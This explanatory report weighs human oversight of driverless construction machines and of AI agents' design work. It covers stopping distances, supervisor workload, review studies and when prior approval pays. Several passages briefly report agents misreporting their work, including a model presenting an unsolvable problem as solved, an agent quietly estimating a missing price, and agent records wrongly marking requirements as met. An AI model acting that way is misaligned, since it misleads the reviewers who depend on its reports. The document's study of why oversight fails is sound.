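Gravis has also worked with HD Hyundai on a 22-ton driverless excavator for a site in Switzerland. The planned excavation is 3 metres deep, 12 metres wide and a kilometre long, according to *HD현대사이트솔루션, 무인 자율 굴착기 첫 인도*, a report in the South Korean newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun. HD Hyundai says the machine can raise productivity by about 120 percent, but the report includes no independent measurement.

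### Accident records

Independent accident statistics for driverless building machines do not appear to exist yet. Companies quote their own safety records, which are short. The trenching start-up told EU-OSHA's researchers that it had received no reports of accidents. Its machines work on customers' sites, so it would know about an injury only if a customer reported one.

Fast Company's *This drum roller doesn't need a driver* gives a similar account of a driverless soil roller made by the start-up Crewline. The roller worked for 30 days on an airport extension in Austin, Texas, and the contractor reported no accidents. If nothing goes wrong in *n* trials, a statistical rule of thumb puts the highest failure rate consistent with the data, at 95 percent confidence, at about 3/*n*. Treating each day as a trial, that is about one accident every ten days. The roller is probably much safer than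 that, but 30 days is too short a period to show it.

Serious accidents with human drivers are rare, so a fair comparison with autonomous machines needs a lot of data. To show that a machine has fewer than one serious accident per 100,000 hours, a company would need about 300,000 hours without one, or 150 machines working 2,000 hours each.

The Machine Record's *Employee Is Struck By AGV And Sustains Broken Leg*, an entry in an online register of incidents, documents an injury involving a related machine. In June 2021 an employee was working on an automated guided vehicle when a second one approached and its forks broke his leg. The register does not establish where this happened, and vehicles of this kind usually work in factories and warehouses. But the case illustrates a danger that will grow if contractors run several driverless machines together, because shutting down one vehicle does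 not protect the person beside it from the others.

There are still good reasons to expect some safety benefits. Sofman says that a 360-degree view removes the blind spots of a human operator, and EU-OSHA says that software does not get tired. A driver who leaves the cab also avoids its vibration, which can cause back pain and other disorders. Bedrock says that construction workers make up 7.5 percent of the US workforce but 20 percent of workplace deaths. That figure includes deaths of every kind, such as falls from roofs, so it is weak evidence of how many lives a driverless excavator could save.

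### Why a remote supervisor cannot be the emergency brake

An emergency stop works only if the machine becomes safe before a person reaches the danger. In the simplest case, the distance needed is the person's walking speed multiplied by the machine's stopping time. If the machine takes 1.5 seconds to stop, a person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 2.4 metres in that time. If a supervisor needs three more seconds to notice the person, recognise the danger and press a button, the distance increases to 7.2 metres.

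The international standard ISO 13855 uses the same reasoning to decide how far a sensor or barrier should be from a hazard. In ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), this is the separation distance *S*. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide from a maker of safety equipment, gives the current formula:

*S* = (*K* × *T*) + *D*<sub>DS</sub> + *Z*

*K* is the speed of approach, which the standard sets at 1.6 metres per second for walking. *T* is the total time from the moment the sensor responds until the machine is safe. *D*<sub>DS</sub> is how far part of the body can get past the safeguard before it responds. *Z* covers other uncertainties, such as measurement errors, reflections and weakening brakes. The simple calculation leaves out *D*<sub>DS</sub> and *Z*, so 2.4 and 7.2 metres are minimum figures.

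They also assume that the hazard stays in one place. For a moving machine, the 2024 edition adds the distance that the hazard travels before it stops:

*S*<sub>M</sub> = *v*<sub>0</sub>*T* − (*d*/2)*t*<sub>m</sub>² + (*a*/2)*t*<sub>c</sub>²

Here *v*<sub>0</sub> is the machine's starting speed, *d* its deceleration, *t*<sub>m</sub> the braking time, *a* any possible acceleration, and *t*<sub>c</sub> the response time of the safety controls. Suppose an excavator drives towards someone at a steady 1 metre per second. Its controls respond in half a second, and it then brakes for one second. It travels 1 metre before it stops, which raises the separation distance from 2.4 to 3.4 metres. With the supervisor's three seconds added, the excavator travels 4 metres and the separation distance rises to 11.2 metres.

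The bucket can move much faster than the tracks. If it is 8 metres from the centre of the machine and swings through a quarter turn in three seconds, it moves at about 4.2 metres per second. It would finish the swing before the supervisor's command arrived.

Even these distances may be too short. ISO 13855 does not cover running, jumping or falling. A worker who runs at 4 metres per second covers 6 metres in 1.5 seconds, and one who slips down the side of an excavation may land beside the bucket with no warning. The trenching system also needs up to a second to detect and classify an obstacle, and someone can walk another 1.6 metres in that time.

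A good remote supervisor can act before the last few seconds, because people are good at guessing where someone is going. On open ground, a supervisor who sees a worker walking towards the machine from 30 metres away has almost 19 seconds to stop it. But this depends on the supervisor watching the right screen at the time, and it doesn't help if the worker steps out from behind a truck. The automatic stop therefore has to work without the supervisor. The supervisor can add protection against dangers that develop slowly, such as a crew setting up too close to tomorrow's trench.

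### Stopping and starting again

If the machine has to stop itself, the stop should not depend on the model that controls the digging. A model that fails to recognise a worker in a muddy jacket might plan a movement through that worker and also fail to trigger a stop. Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *Safety for UGVs* describes a safety monitor for unmanned ground vehicles that is completely independent of the vehicle's other systems. The monitor can slow or stop the vehicle if it breaks one of a set of rules, and engineers can test the monitor separately. A structural solver is similarly independent when it checks a frame an LLM designed. Bedrock refers to a "safety architecture" but does not say whether its automatic stop is independent in this way.

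Tampere University's *Conceptual safety system could protect humans when working automated machines* (2025) describes the Safety Reasoning Module, a still-conceptual design meant to keep the operator of an off-road machine in control if something goes wrong.

A stopped machine can still be dangerous. ISO 17757 distinguishes a halted state, in which all motion has stopped and an operator must act to resume it, from a safe state, in which the remaining risk is acceptable. An excavator that stops with a loaded bucket above a truck, or blocking the only road out of a pit, is halted but not in a safe state, so someone has to decide how to move it.

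Restarting a machine needs at least as much care as stopping it. Bedrock's excavator stays still until the area is clear, and the trenching system pauses until it is safe to resume. But a person who climbs into the trench may be out of view of every camera, and an automatic restart would then put them in danger. ISO 13855 calls for extra protection against unexpected restarts wherever a person can be completely inside the safeguarded area.

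Requiring a supervisor to approve every restart would solve this problem, but on a busy site it could mean dozens of approvals a day just because people walked past. A reasonable compromise would let the machine restart by itself if its sensors tracked the person all the way out of the area, and require approval if the sensors lost track of the person.

Heavy Equipment Guide reports on a system from RodRadar and Xwatch that automatically stops an excavator before it strikes something but lets the operator override the stop. An operator in the cab can look at the ground before doing so, but a remote supervisor would have only the machine's sensors to go by, and those sensors may be at fault.

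### How many machines one person can supervise

Driverless machines save little labour if each one needs its own full-time supervisor. Robotics researchers estimate how many robots a person can handle with a measure called fan-out. If a machine works alone for a time *N* between interventions, and each intervention takes a time *I*, then:

fan-out = *N*/*I* + 1

Suppose an excavator works alone for 30 minutes and then needs five minutes of help. While it works, the supervisor can help six others for five minutes each, so the fan-out is 30/5 + 1, or seven machines.

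This result holds only if the machines call one after another, but real calls sometimes coincide. The table shows what happens if calls come at random, with the same averages of 30 and five minutes. The figures come from a standard queueing calculation, which assumes that both times are exponentially distributed.

| Machines per supervisor | Calls that find the supervisor busy | Average wait before help | Machines working at any time, on average |
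|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14% | 0.7 minutes | 1.7 |
| 4 | 41% | 2.7 minutes | 3.2 |
| 7 | 74% | 7.9 minutes | 4.9 |

With seven machines, almost three quarters of the calls have to wait, and about two machines are idle at any time. Four machines per supervisor would be more sensible if delays are expensive, and safer if a halted machine can block a road or leave a load hanging.

If each intervention takes ten minutes instead of five, the fan-out falls from seven to four. Robohub's *Seamless transitions between autonomous robot capabilities and human intervention in construction robotics* (2022) reproduces part of a paper by researchers at Stanford University, who argue that the controls for construction robots are often too simple for such interventions. A supervisor may be able to start and stop several robots but struggle to recover from a failure, because a joystick and a camera picture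 do not let them feel what a tool is touching. The researchers propose haptic controls, which reproduce the contact forces in the operator's hand. They apply the idea to welding and sealing joints, but a sense of resistance would also help someone free a bucket that has caught on a pipe.

False alarms reduce the fan-out too. If an excavator stops for shadows and dust, and someone has to clear each stop, it might work alone for only ten minutes at a time, and the fan-out would then be three. A contractor with too few supervisors may be tempted to make the sensors less sensitive, which would reduce stops but increase the chance of missing a person.

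Calls may also come at the same time because they share a cause. On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo's driverless taxis contributed to a traffic jam in San Francisco when they could not navigate the gridlock. Sofman, who used to work at Waymo, told Construction Dive that Bedrock is less exposed to such surges because its machines are on sites all over the country. That helps with local problems such as a storm, but not with a faulty software update or a network failure, which could affect every site at once. Bedrock also plans to have excavators, bulldozers and trucks work as a team, where one stuck excavator could soon leave several trucks waiting.

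The number of supervisors will matter more as Bedrock Robotics' fleet grows. NDTV Profit's *Two Years After It Started, Self-Driving Excavators Venture Bedrock Robotics Is Worth* reports that the company raised $600 million in October 2026 and plans to work on more sites and hire more people to support customers. Bedrock has not announced how many machines each supervisor handles.

Fan-out is also misleading for very reliable machines. If an excavator needs five minutes of help once in an eight-hour shift, the formula gives 97 machines per supervisor, which is more than anyone could watch. The formula counts only the time the supervisor spends answering calls for help, and a machine digging steadily in the wrong place does not trigger one. A contractor who wants the supervisor to notice such errors has to allow time for checking machines that seem to be working well. Even then, people who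 rarely find a problem tend to check less carefully.

### What the safety standard and EU law require

ISO 17757 applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous machines for earthmoving and mining. Following it is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. The current edition, *Earth-moving machinery and mining* (2019), replaced the 2017 edition and was confirmed by ISO in 2024.

The 2017 edition requires every machine to be able to stop itself with its own equipment. It also requires that people can stop the machine from a safe distance. If a remote supervisor system controls the machines, it must include an "all-stop" command that halts every machine under the operator's control. If the risk assessment shows a need, people must also have a separate remote stop device that halts every machine within a certain range. After either kind of stop, an operator has to intervene before the machines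 can move again.

A remote stop device would have been useful in the 2021 accident involving two guided vehicles if the employee had seen the second one coming. Using one is quicker than phoning an office, but it depends on human reactions.

The 2017 edition also recommends that suppliers state the expected and maximum delay between a stop command and the start of braking. A contractor should ask for these figures, because a machine's braking test measures only the time from when the brakes receive the command until the machine stops. It leaves out the time that the sensors take to detect a person and the controls take to respond. If those steps take a second and braking takes another 1.5 seconds, a person can walk 4 metres before the machine stops, compared with 2.4 metres during braking alone.

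People near the machines need to know what to expect. The 2017 edition recommends a flashing blue light for autonomous mode and a flashing green one for manual mode. It also defines an autonomous operating zone, where machines may work in autonomous mode, and a physical or electronic system that controls who and what can enter. Bedrock says that its excavators need no "operational barriers". This does not by itself conflict with the standard, since an electronic system could control access instead, but the company does not say in its announcement whether it uses one.

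ISO 17757 covers a specific group of machines, so its requirements take precedence over those of ISO 13855 where the two differ. The separation formula in ISO 13855 is still useful for checking a supplier's claims.

The EU's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230), which replaces an older directive, sets binding rules for remote supervision from 20 January 2027. Where relevant, an autonomous mobile machine must have a "supervisory function" that lets a person receive information from it remotely. The supervisor may use this function only to stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and state. These commands must work only when the supervisor can see the machine's working area, directly or indirectly, and its protective devices are operational. The machine must alert the supervisor to dangerous situations that need intervention, and it must not be able to operate if the supervisory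 function is inactive.

These rules fit the division of work that the stopping distances suggest, in which the protective devices have to deal with a person who suddenly appears and the supervisor deals with alerts and recovery. The rules also make it harder for one person to supervise many machines. A supervisor who has to view the area before restarting a machine needs more time for each call, and a lost connection should stop the machine and create another call.

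### Liability for site robots

After an accident, a court may have to decide whether the machine's maker, the contractor, the site manager or the supervisor was responsible. The UK has no law specifically for construction robots, according to *Construction robotics* (2026), by the law firm Stevens & Bolton. Existing rules on workplace safety, work equipment and construction management apply instead, and those with duties under them remain responsible for risk assessment, supervision and control.

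Stevens & Bolton nevertheless see a potential "liability gap". If a robot misjudges the condition of a site or overlooks defective work, responsibility could lie with its supplier, the firm that integrated it, the contractor or the team that supervised it. Many suppliers are young companies that may be unwilling or unable to accept the risks of a major project, and one large claim could put such a company in financial difficulty. The contractor might then lose both compensation and support for its machines. Insurance does not reliably fill the gap, because insurers have not yet settled on a standard policy for these robots.

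The firm advises contractors to assess a supplier's finances before relying on its machines and to have a manual alternative ready. Contracts should also specify who is responsible for supervision, emergency stops, maintenance, software updates and training. Software updates need particular attention because they can change how a machine behaves after the contractor has assessed its risks.

Naming a supervisor in a contract does not give that person control over everything the machine does. Suppose a worker steps out from behind a truck 4 metres from a moving bucket, and the automatic stop fails. At walking speed, the worker reaches the bucket in 2.5 seconds. A supervisor who needs three seconds to react could not prevent the accident, even while watching the right screen. Blaming the supervisor would repeat the problem Samsami identifies in human review of software, where a person is held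 responsible without the power to act.

The supervisor would be in a weaker position if the machine had sent an alert about a blocked sensor ten minutes earlier and they had restarted it without looking. To tell these cases apart, an investigator would need a record of when the sensors detected the worker, when the machine issued each alert, what the supervisor could see, and when they pressed stop. The contract should settle who keeps that record, since the supplier that stores the data may also face the claim.

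## Whether human reviewers catch the errors

A person reviewing a drawing can take hours, while the supervisor of a moving excavator has seconds to react, so review should catch many errors that supervision would miss. Developers of design software rely on reviewers to catch errors. *Generative Floor Plan Design with LLMs via Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), for example, recommends that qualified architects and engineers review a model's floor plans when the stakes are high.

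The case for human review depends on the reviewer having the information to spot an error, the time to look for it, the skill to recognise it, and the power to refuse the work. A reviewer who lacks any of these can still sign the drawing, so a signature alone does not show that the reviewer had all four.

### Automation bias

Automation bias, or unchecked trust in automated recommendations, leads to two kinds of error. People make errors of commission when they follow wrong advice, such as when an engineer approves an undersized beam because the software recommended it. They make errors of omission when they overlook a problem that the software failed to flag, such as a load it left out.

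*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described operators in process plants who watched automatic controls and had to take over when something went wrong. Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even highly motivated people can keep their attention on a display for only about half an hour if very little happens on it. Making operators keep a log did not solve this, because "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are". She saw a deeper difficulty in the fact that a company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check those decisions. The operator cannot repeat the computer's work in real time and can only judge whether the result seems acceptable.

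Samsami cites two later experiments on this bias, by Skitka and colleagues in 1999 and 2000, and a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that the bias is stronger when checking takes effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a similar result from a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra work or if they viewed AI favourably.

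How often people switch from their own answer to wrong AI advice varies by group. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares people at the US Military Academy at West Point with the general public, and reports a rate of 9.0 percent in one group and 3.9 percent in the other. The experiment did not cover errors of omission, which matter more when an agent leaves something out.

Expertise also seems to help. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the nine used paid online workers, who had no stake in the task and little knowledge of it. Among studies where specialists did tasks like those in their own work, three found much weaker evidence of bias and four found none. This is encouraging for engineers, though a short experiment may not show how specialists behave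 after months with a system that is usually right.

### What reviewers can see

An agent's final report may omit a fact the reviewer needs. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) reports that a model can notice that a problem has no solution and still present it as solved. Many agents also display a trace of their steps, so that users can examine more than the final answer.

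*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people find errors with such traces. Each study had twelve participants, all employees of a large technology firm. The agent, Magentic-UI, browses the web and writes code.

In the first study, participants used the agent's standard display, a long list of actions with summaries and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the twelve answers were wrong. In six runs, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of those six participants noticed, and none of the three reached the correct answer.

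The second study compared three shorter displays of finished tasks. Participants detected 39 percent of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52 percent with a written summary linked to screenshots, and 65 percent with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The checklist also took the longest to use. Each display came with different questions, which may explain some of the difference.

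Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable. This may be why the flowchart did worst, since it showed a sensible sequence of steps but not whether the agent had carried out each one correctly.

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues linked the checklist to the full trace and compared this display with the standard one. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with each display. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants could use the web freely and had about five minutes per answer. Overall accuracy was 73 percent with the standard display and 77 percent with the new one, a difference of two judgements out of 48.

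Participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display, as calculated from the published averages. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from participants no longer rejecting correct answers. However, their average confidence when they wrongly accepted an answer rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. The size of that increase is very uncertain because it is based on eleven judgements with each display.

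The ticks on the checklist may have contributed to this confidence. The researchers prepared the checklist by hand from the agent's own trace, so if the agent wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the participant saw a green tick beside it. A structural checklist that took its figures from an agent's record would likewise put a tick beside the plant-room beam that the agent had sized for 2.5 kilonewtons per square metre instead of 7.5.

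These studies are good evidence that giving reviewers more information, in a clearer form, does not necessarily help them find more errors. They do not establish how often engineers find errors, because they were small and tested everyday questions on people who had little practice with the displays.

### How experienced developers review an agent's work

People at work have less time for each check than volunteers in an experiment do. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced software developers in July and August 2025 about how they oversee coding agents. The developers set limits before a task, such as files the agent must never delete. They also planned the work with the agent and reviewed the result. They rarely watched the agent while it worked, probably because they gave it small tasks that it finished quickly.

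The developers found the code hard to review because there was a lot of it and they had not written it. One developer spent a long time trying to change a font size. When an agent fixed one fault, it might also change something else, so the developer had to read everything again.

The developers therefore took shortcuts. The table adds an equivalent for structural design, with an error that each shortcut could miss.

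| Developers' shortcut | Equivalent in structural design | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Treat the agent's plan as a record of what it did | Read the agent's summary of the loads instead of the structural model | A load in the summary but not in the model |
| Treat passed tests as proof that the code is correct | Treat a solver's pass as proof that the frame is safe | A rule that nobody included in the check |
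| Skim the output for anything odd | Glance over the drawing | An eight-metre span that should be ten |
| Trust the agent on unfamiliar subjects | Let a drainage specialist accept a tower frame | Most errors that need specialist knowledge |

Some developers read all the code instead of relying on shortcuts. One who worked on a larger system said, "I read every single line. I approve every single line." Another released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and finding that the lines "looked legit". The second developer had the time and information to review the code, but may not have had the skill to recognise a subtle fault.

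Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations, because nobody can read everything an agent produces. That is fair, but interviews cannot show how many faults the shortcuts let through. Also, 12 of the 17 developers worked for the same company as the researchers, and most of the tasks were small.

### Whether oversight wears away skill

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that the longer people use agents, the less skilled they become at reviewing the agents' work. People who delegate a task stop practising it, so they become worse at noticing when the agent does it badly.

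Mitchell and colleagues draw their evidence from other researchers' work. They cite Bainbridge, who observed that physical skills deteriorate without use and that people retrieve knowledge more easily if they use it often. She feared that the first operators of automated plants were relying on skills from their years of manual control, which later generations would not have. The newer work they cite includes early evidence that people who write essays with an LLM show less connectivity between brain areas, developers' own accounts of boredom and lost attention, and interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues, on which Passi also worked.

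This evidence makes the thesis plausible without proving it. The essay study measured people while they wrote, and the interviews record how developers work at one point in time. A direct test would follow the same reviewers for months and measure whether they caught fewer errors at the end. Bainbridge also suggested that skills should survive in operators who deal with frequent alarms, because they get plenty of practice in controlling the plant. By the same reasoning, an engineer who regularly finds faults in an agent's designs and corrects them personally might keep their skills, while one who spends all day approving nearly faultless designs would get much less practice.

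Mitchell and colleagues suggest that reviewer fatigue could also affect the agents themselves, because developers often train models on human feedback. If tired reviewers approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim, and developers treat those approvals as a sign of quality, training may produce agents whose work is even easier to approve without thought. The researchers do not demonstrate this effect in a working system.

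Mitchell and colleagues also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. This difference shows that overseeing an agent is harder, but not that people cannot learn to do it. Their answer to another objection, that better displays will solve the problem, is stronger. They argue that explanations can increase unjustified trust, which is consistent with the higher confidence found in the Magentic-UI study.

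They propose remedies in six groups:

- adding deliberate effort, for example by having reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's;
- asking for fewer approvals, and grouping related actions so that a person can judge them together;
- monitoring the quality of review, for example with planted errors or by tracking whether reviewers spend less and less time on each item;
- training, including regular practice of the underlying work without AI;
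- breaks, shifts and rotation between tasks;
- choosing reviewers who have the right expertise and do not benefit from approving the work.

Mitchell and colleagues admit that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that a measure can lose its value once it becomes a target. If a firm rewards long review times, for example, a reviewer can inflate theirs by leaving a drawing open during lunch.

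### Evidence from architects and engineers

Published studies that measure how many errors architects or engineers catch in an AI agent's work are hard to find. The closest studies examine how designers choose among AI-generated designs, or when they trust those designs.

In *Ceci N'est Pas un Drone* (2025), engineers chose among AI-generated designs shown in different forms, including pictures and performance figures, and the form changed their choices. They preferred the best-performing designs as long as they looked traditional and symmetrical. A reviewer with this preference might reject a sound frame because it looks odd and approve one with a hidden fault because it looks conventional, although the experiment did not test error detection.

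In *Generative AI and Extended Reality in Collaborative Architectural Design Education* (2026), one student in an architecture studio asked for a ten-foot wall and noticed that the model had not made it ten feet. Other students found it hard to judge how a building would fit its surroundings because information about the site was missing or out of date. Students could check a dimension they had requested, but not a building's fit with neighbouring buildings that the model left out.

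Designers can also be too suspicious of AI. *When Discourse Stalls* (2025) describes senior architects at one firm who dismissed AI designs as "unreliable" and ended the discussion there. Rejecting every AI design keeps out the software's errors, but the firm gains nothing from using it. Participants in *Development and applications of Generative AI in architectural design studios* (2026) were more selective. They used AI mainly in the uncertain phases of design, and less or not at all once the design became more definite.

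*Considerations for an Integrated Detector Design at FCC-ee* (2026) records a favourable case from physics, in which a physicist explored the design of a particle detector with an AI system. The physicist caught a factor-of-two error, a circular argument and several unsuitable choices of technology. An expert who questions an AI system closely can therefore find serious errors. The case does not show how many errors the physicist missed, and one long conversation is very different from reviewing a queue of drawings every day.

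The findings from software probably carry over best where structural review resembles code review. An engineer who reviews an agent's frame also faces a large amount of material that someone else produced, and may be tempted to treat a passed check as proof. Engineers have some advantages, such as established codes, solvers that test the arithmetic independently, and a licence at stake. But they get less feedback on which of their approvals were wrong, because a structural fault may not show for years, while a developer can often run a program and see it fail within minutes. Shortcuts and misplaced confidence are likely to recur in design offices, but the figure of 13 errors in 24 should not be used to predict an engineer's performance.

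### The power to refuse

None of these experiments tested what happens when rejecting an AI's output has negative consequences. For example, participants who rejected Magentic-UI's answer did not delay a project or annoy a client by doing so.

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents that call for people to oversee software used in decisions such as bail or welfare. He found that most research suggests people cannot reliably provide the oversight the policies require, yet the policies let vendors and agencies shift the blame to front-line workers. Samsami bases her doubts about human review partly on Green's work.

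Green proposes moving the main burden from the individual to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify its use in writing, with evidence that the planned human oversight works, and the public would have to review and approve the justification. His review covers government and predates today's AI agents, but a design firm could apply the same principle by testing its reviewers on an agent's work before promising clients that an engineer will check everything.

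Formal authority to intervene is also not enough if managers discourage its use. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual. The operators may have been wrong to switch, but the example shows that managers can stop operators from using a control that is available to them.

### Review capacity

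Firms can easily state their review capacity as a number, as Samsami demands. Suppose an agent issues 120 items a day, such as revised details and answers to contractors' questions, and carefully checking each one takes 12 minutes. Checking them all would take 24 hours. A reviewer with six hours available can check 30 items, or a quarter of them. If she finds 80 percent of the errors in the items she checks, and errors are equally likely in every item, she catches 20 percent of all the errors (0.25 × 0.80).

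If one item in twenty contains an error, the agent makes six errors a day and the reviewer misses an average of 4.8. She could instead spend three minutes on each of the 120 items. She would catch more errors this way if a quick look found more than 20 percent of them, but it would probably miss the ones that require opening another document, such as a load taken from the wrong row of a specification.

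The table compares four remedies, each used alone. Its figures are based on the assumptions that the 30 riskiest items contain 60 percent of the errors, and that forming an independent judgement lengthens each check to 18 minutes and raises the detection rate to 90 percent.

| Arrangement | Real items checked per day | Share of errors caught | Errors missed per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 30 | 20% | 4.8 |
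| Agent issues 60 items instead of 120 | 30 | 40% | 1.8 |
| Reviewer checks the 30 riskiest items | 30 | 48% | 3.1 |
| One planted error a day | 29 | 19% | 4.8 |
| Independent judgement on every item checked | 20 | 15% | 5.1 |

Halving the agent's output leaves the fewest errors, because the agent makes fewer and the reviewer checks a larger share of the work. A firm can do this by limiting what the agent may issue, or by using software to settle questions that need no judgement. Grouping items helps only if they share documents that the reviewer then has to open only once, so ten unrelated details in one package still take two hours to check.

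**Risk-based sampling** catches the largest share of errors, but only if the firm knows which items are likely to contain them. If the 30 items ranked riskiest contain only 10 percent of the errors, the reviewer will catch 8 percent, which is worse than choosing at random. She can guard against this by checking the 24 riskiest items and six random ones from the rest. Under the table's assumptions, the share of errors she catches falls from 48 to about 41 percent, but over time the random checks show whether the ranking is wrong. A sensible ranking would also account for the harm an error could do, so a column load would come before a room label.

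**Planted errors** test whether the reviewer really finds 80 percent of errors, but they hardly change how many real ones she catches. A small test gives only a rough estimate. If she finds eight out of ten, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 49 to 94 percent. With 40 out of 50, the range narrows to about 67 to 89 percent. The errors also have to be realistic. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) used errors that an AI system could plausibly make by misreading a task or reasoning incompletely, which is a better model than an obvious misprint. Bainbridge warned that artificially raising a computer's failure rate would make operators distrust it, so a firm should plant few errors and tell reviewers about the practice. It must also remove every planted error before anyone builds from the documents.

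Samsami cites experiments in which deliberate effort to judge independently reduced people's reliance on wrong advice. But this takes time, and a reviewer who already finds 80 percent of errors has little room to improve. Even if the extra check let her find every error, she would catch more overall only if it took less than 15 minutes. If she were finding only 40 percent of planted errors, a check that doubled her detection rate would be worth using if it took less than 24 minutes.

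This method makes more sense if reviewers use it only for the few values that everything else depends on. Before opening the agent's record, an engineer could write down the floor load she expects for each type of room. If she has written 7.5 for the plant room, the agent's 2.5 will be hard to overlook.

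## When approval must come before the action

A firm with little time for review has to decide which of an AI system's actions need a person's approval first. Requiring approval delays the work, but it can prevent losses that reviewers could only record afterward.

The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities by more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, followed a meeting in Singapore that May. Its companion report on AI agents includes a principle of human oversight. Because nobody can approve every step of a long task, people should make decisions at defined points, chosen according to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. Between those points they can monitor the agent, review its actions in batches, or use other software to help them watch it. The agent should start with limited autonomy, and people can relax the approvals if it proves reliable.

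The companion report also describes Singapore's framework for AI agents, which gives four triggers for approval: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour, and limits the user has set. None of this is binding. The principle also gives no figure for how risky an action must be to require approval, or how long an agent must perform well before approvals can lapse. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes that existing examples of well-placed human involvement do not establish the correct threshold, especially for operators who supervise many agents at once.

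### The case for more control and the case for less

Mitchell and colleagues argue that people should be more closely involved while an agent works, judging its actions as it runs. Testing beforehand is not enough, they say, because an agent is useful for finding its own route to a goal, and nobody can list in advance every sequence of actions it might take. Testing long sequences well also costs more than most organisations that deploy agents can afford. Reviewing the output afterwards is not enough either, because some errors leave no sign in it. An earlier paper co-written by Mitchell, *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), argues that the risks to people grow as they give up more control. It would rule out agents that can write and run their own code beyond set limits.

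The argument for requiring approval beforehand is strongest for irreversible actions. If an agent asks for approval only after taking such an action, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* calls the exchange "notification rather than control".

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) advises against rules that make people approve every action, because such rules add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Usage data from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, suggest that experienced users supervise the agent instead of approving each action. New users let it run without approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, compared with more than 40 percent among users with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. In a sample of nearly a million actions by customers' agents,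 only 0.8 percent appeared irreversible.

Anthropic's best evidence came later, from an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that the testers caught 13.6 percent of dangerous commands, while an automatic classifier caught 89 percent. The researchers replaced one permission request in each coding session with an obviously dangerous command, without telling the testers what the experiment measured, according to ITmedia's *「危険コマンド停止率、AIは89％、人間だと14％」 Claude Codeが「自動モード」をデフォルトにした理由* (2026). Testers caught about 17 percent of the commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

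ITmedia also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that people had approved, and that people blocked six that the classifier had allowed. If a person had reviewed only the commands the classifier allowed, they would have caught six of its 116 misses, or about 5 percent.

These results come from a company with a commercial interest in agents that need less attention, and the testers had nothing of their own to lose. The 0.8 percent figure is also less reassuring than it looks, because it amounts to about 8,000 actions in the sample and Claude itself classified the actions, one at a time. Nearly half of the actions were in software, where programmers can often test a change before they release it, whereas a contractor cannot pour a column as a trial.

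Still, the two sides nearly agree about irreversible actions. Anthropic recommends that users review high-risk changes, such as those to critical infrastructure, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic to put AI in charge of reviewing Claude Code actions* (2026). Mitchell and colleagues want fewer and better-placed approvals. Neither side offers a way to calculate whether a particular approval's benefits outweigh its drawbacks.

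### A simple test

The following test is an illustration and not a standard. Prior approval pays when:

*p* × *q* × *L* > *C*

Here *p* is the chance that the action contains a harmful error, *q* is the chance that the reviewer catches it, and *L* is the irreversible loss. *C* is the burden of the review, including the time that people and machines spend waiting for it. Negligence law similarly weighs the burden of an available precaution against the seriousness of the harm (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026, *Law at the Speed of AI*).

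Suppose a contractor is about to pour concrete columns that an agent designed. There is a 1 percent chance of a serious error, which an engineer would catch 70 percent of the time. An uncaught error would cause an unrecoverable loss of £200,000. On average, requiring approval saves 0.01 × 0.7 × £200,000 = £1,400. The engineer's review costs £500, so it is worth doing.

If the engineer is overloaded and catches only 20 percent of errors, the same review saves £400, which is less than it costs. But the contractor should not simply drop the review. The table adds the cost of review to the average loss from errors that get through.

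| Arrangement | Review | Average loss from missed errors | Total per pour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | £0 | £2,000 | £2,000 |
| Overloaded engineer, who catches 20% | £500 | £1,600 | £2,100 |
| Engineer with enough time, who catches 70% | £500 | £600 | £1,100 |

A good review is the cheapest arrangement. The contractor could bring in a second engineer or slow the machine down enough for the first to keep up. Slowing it down is better than no review if the delay costs less than £900 per pour.

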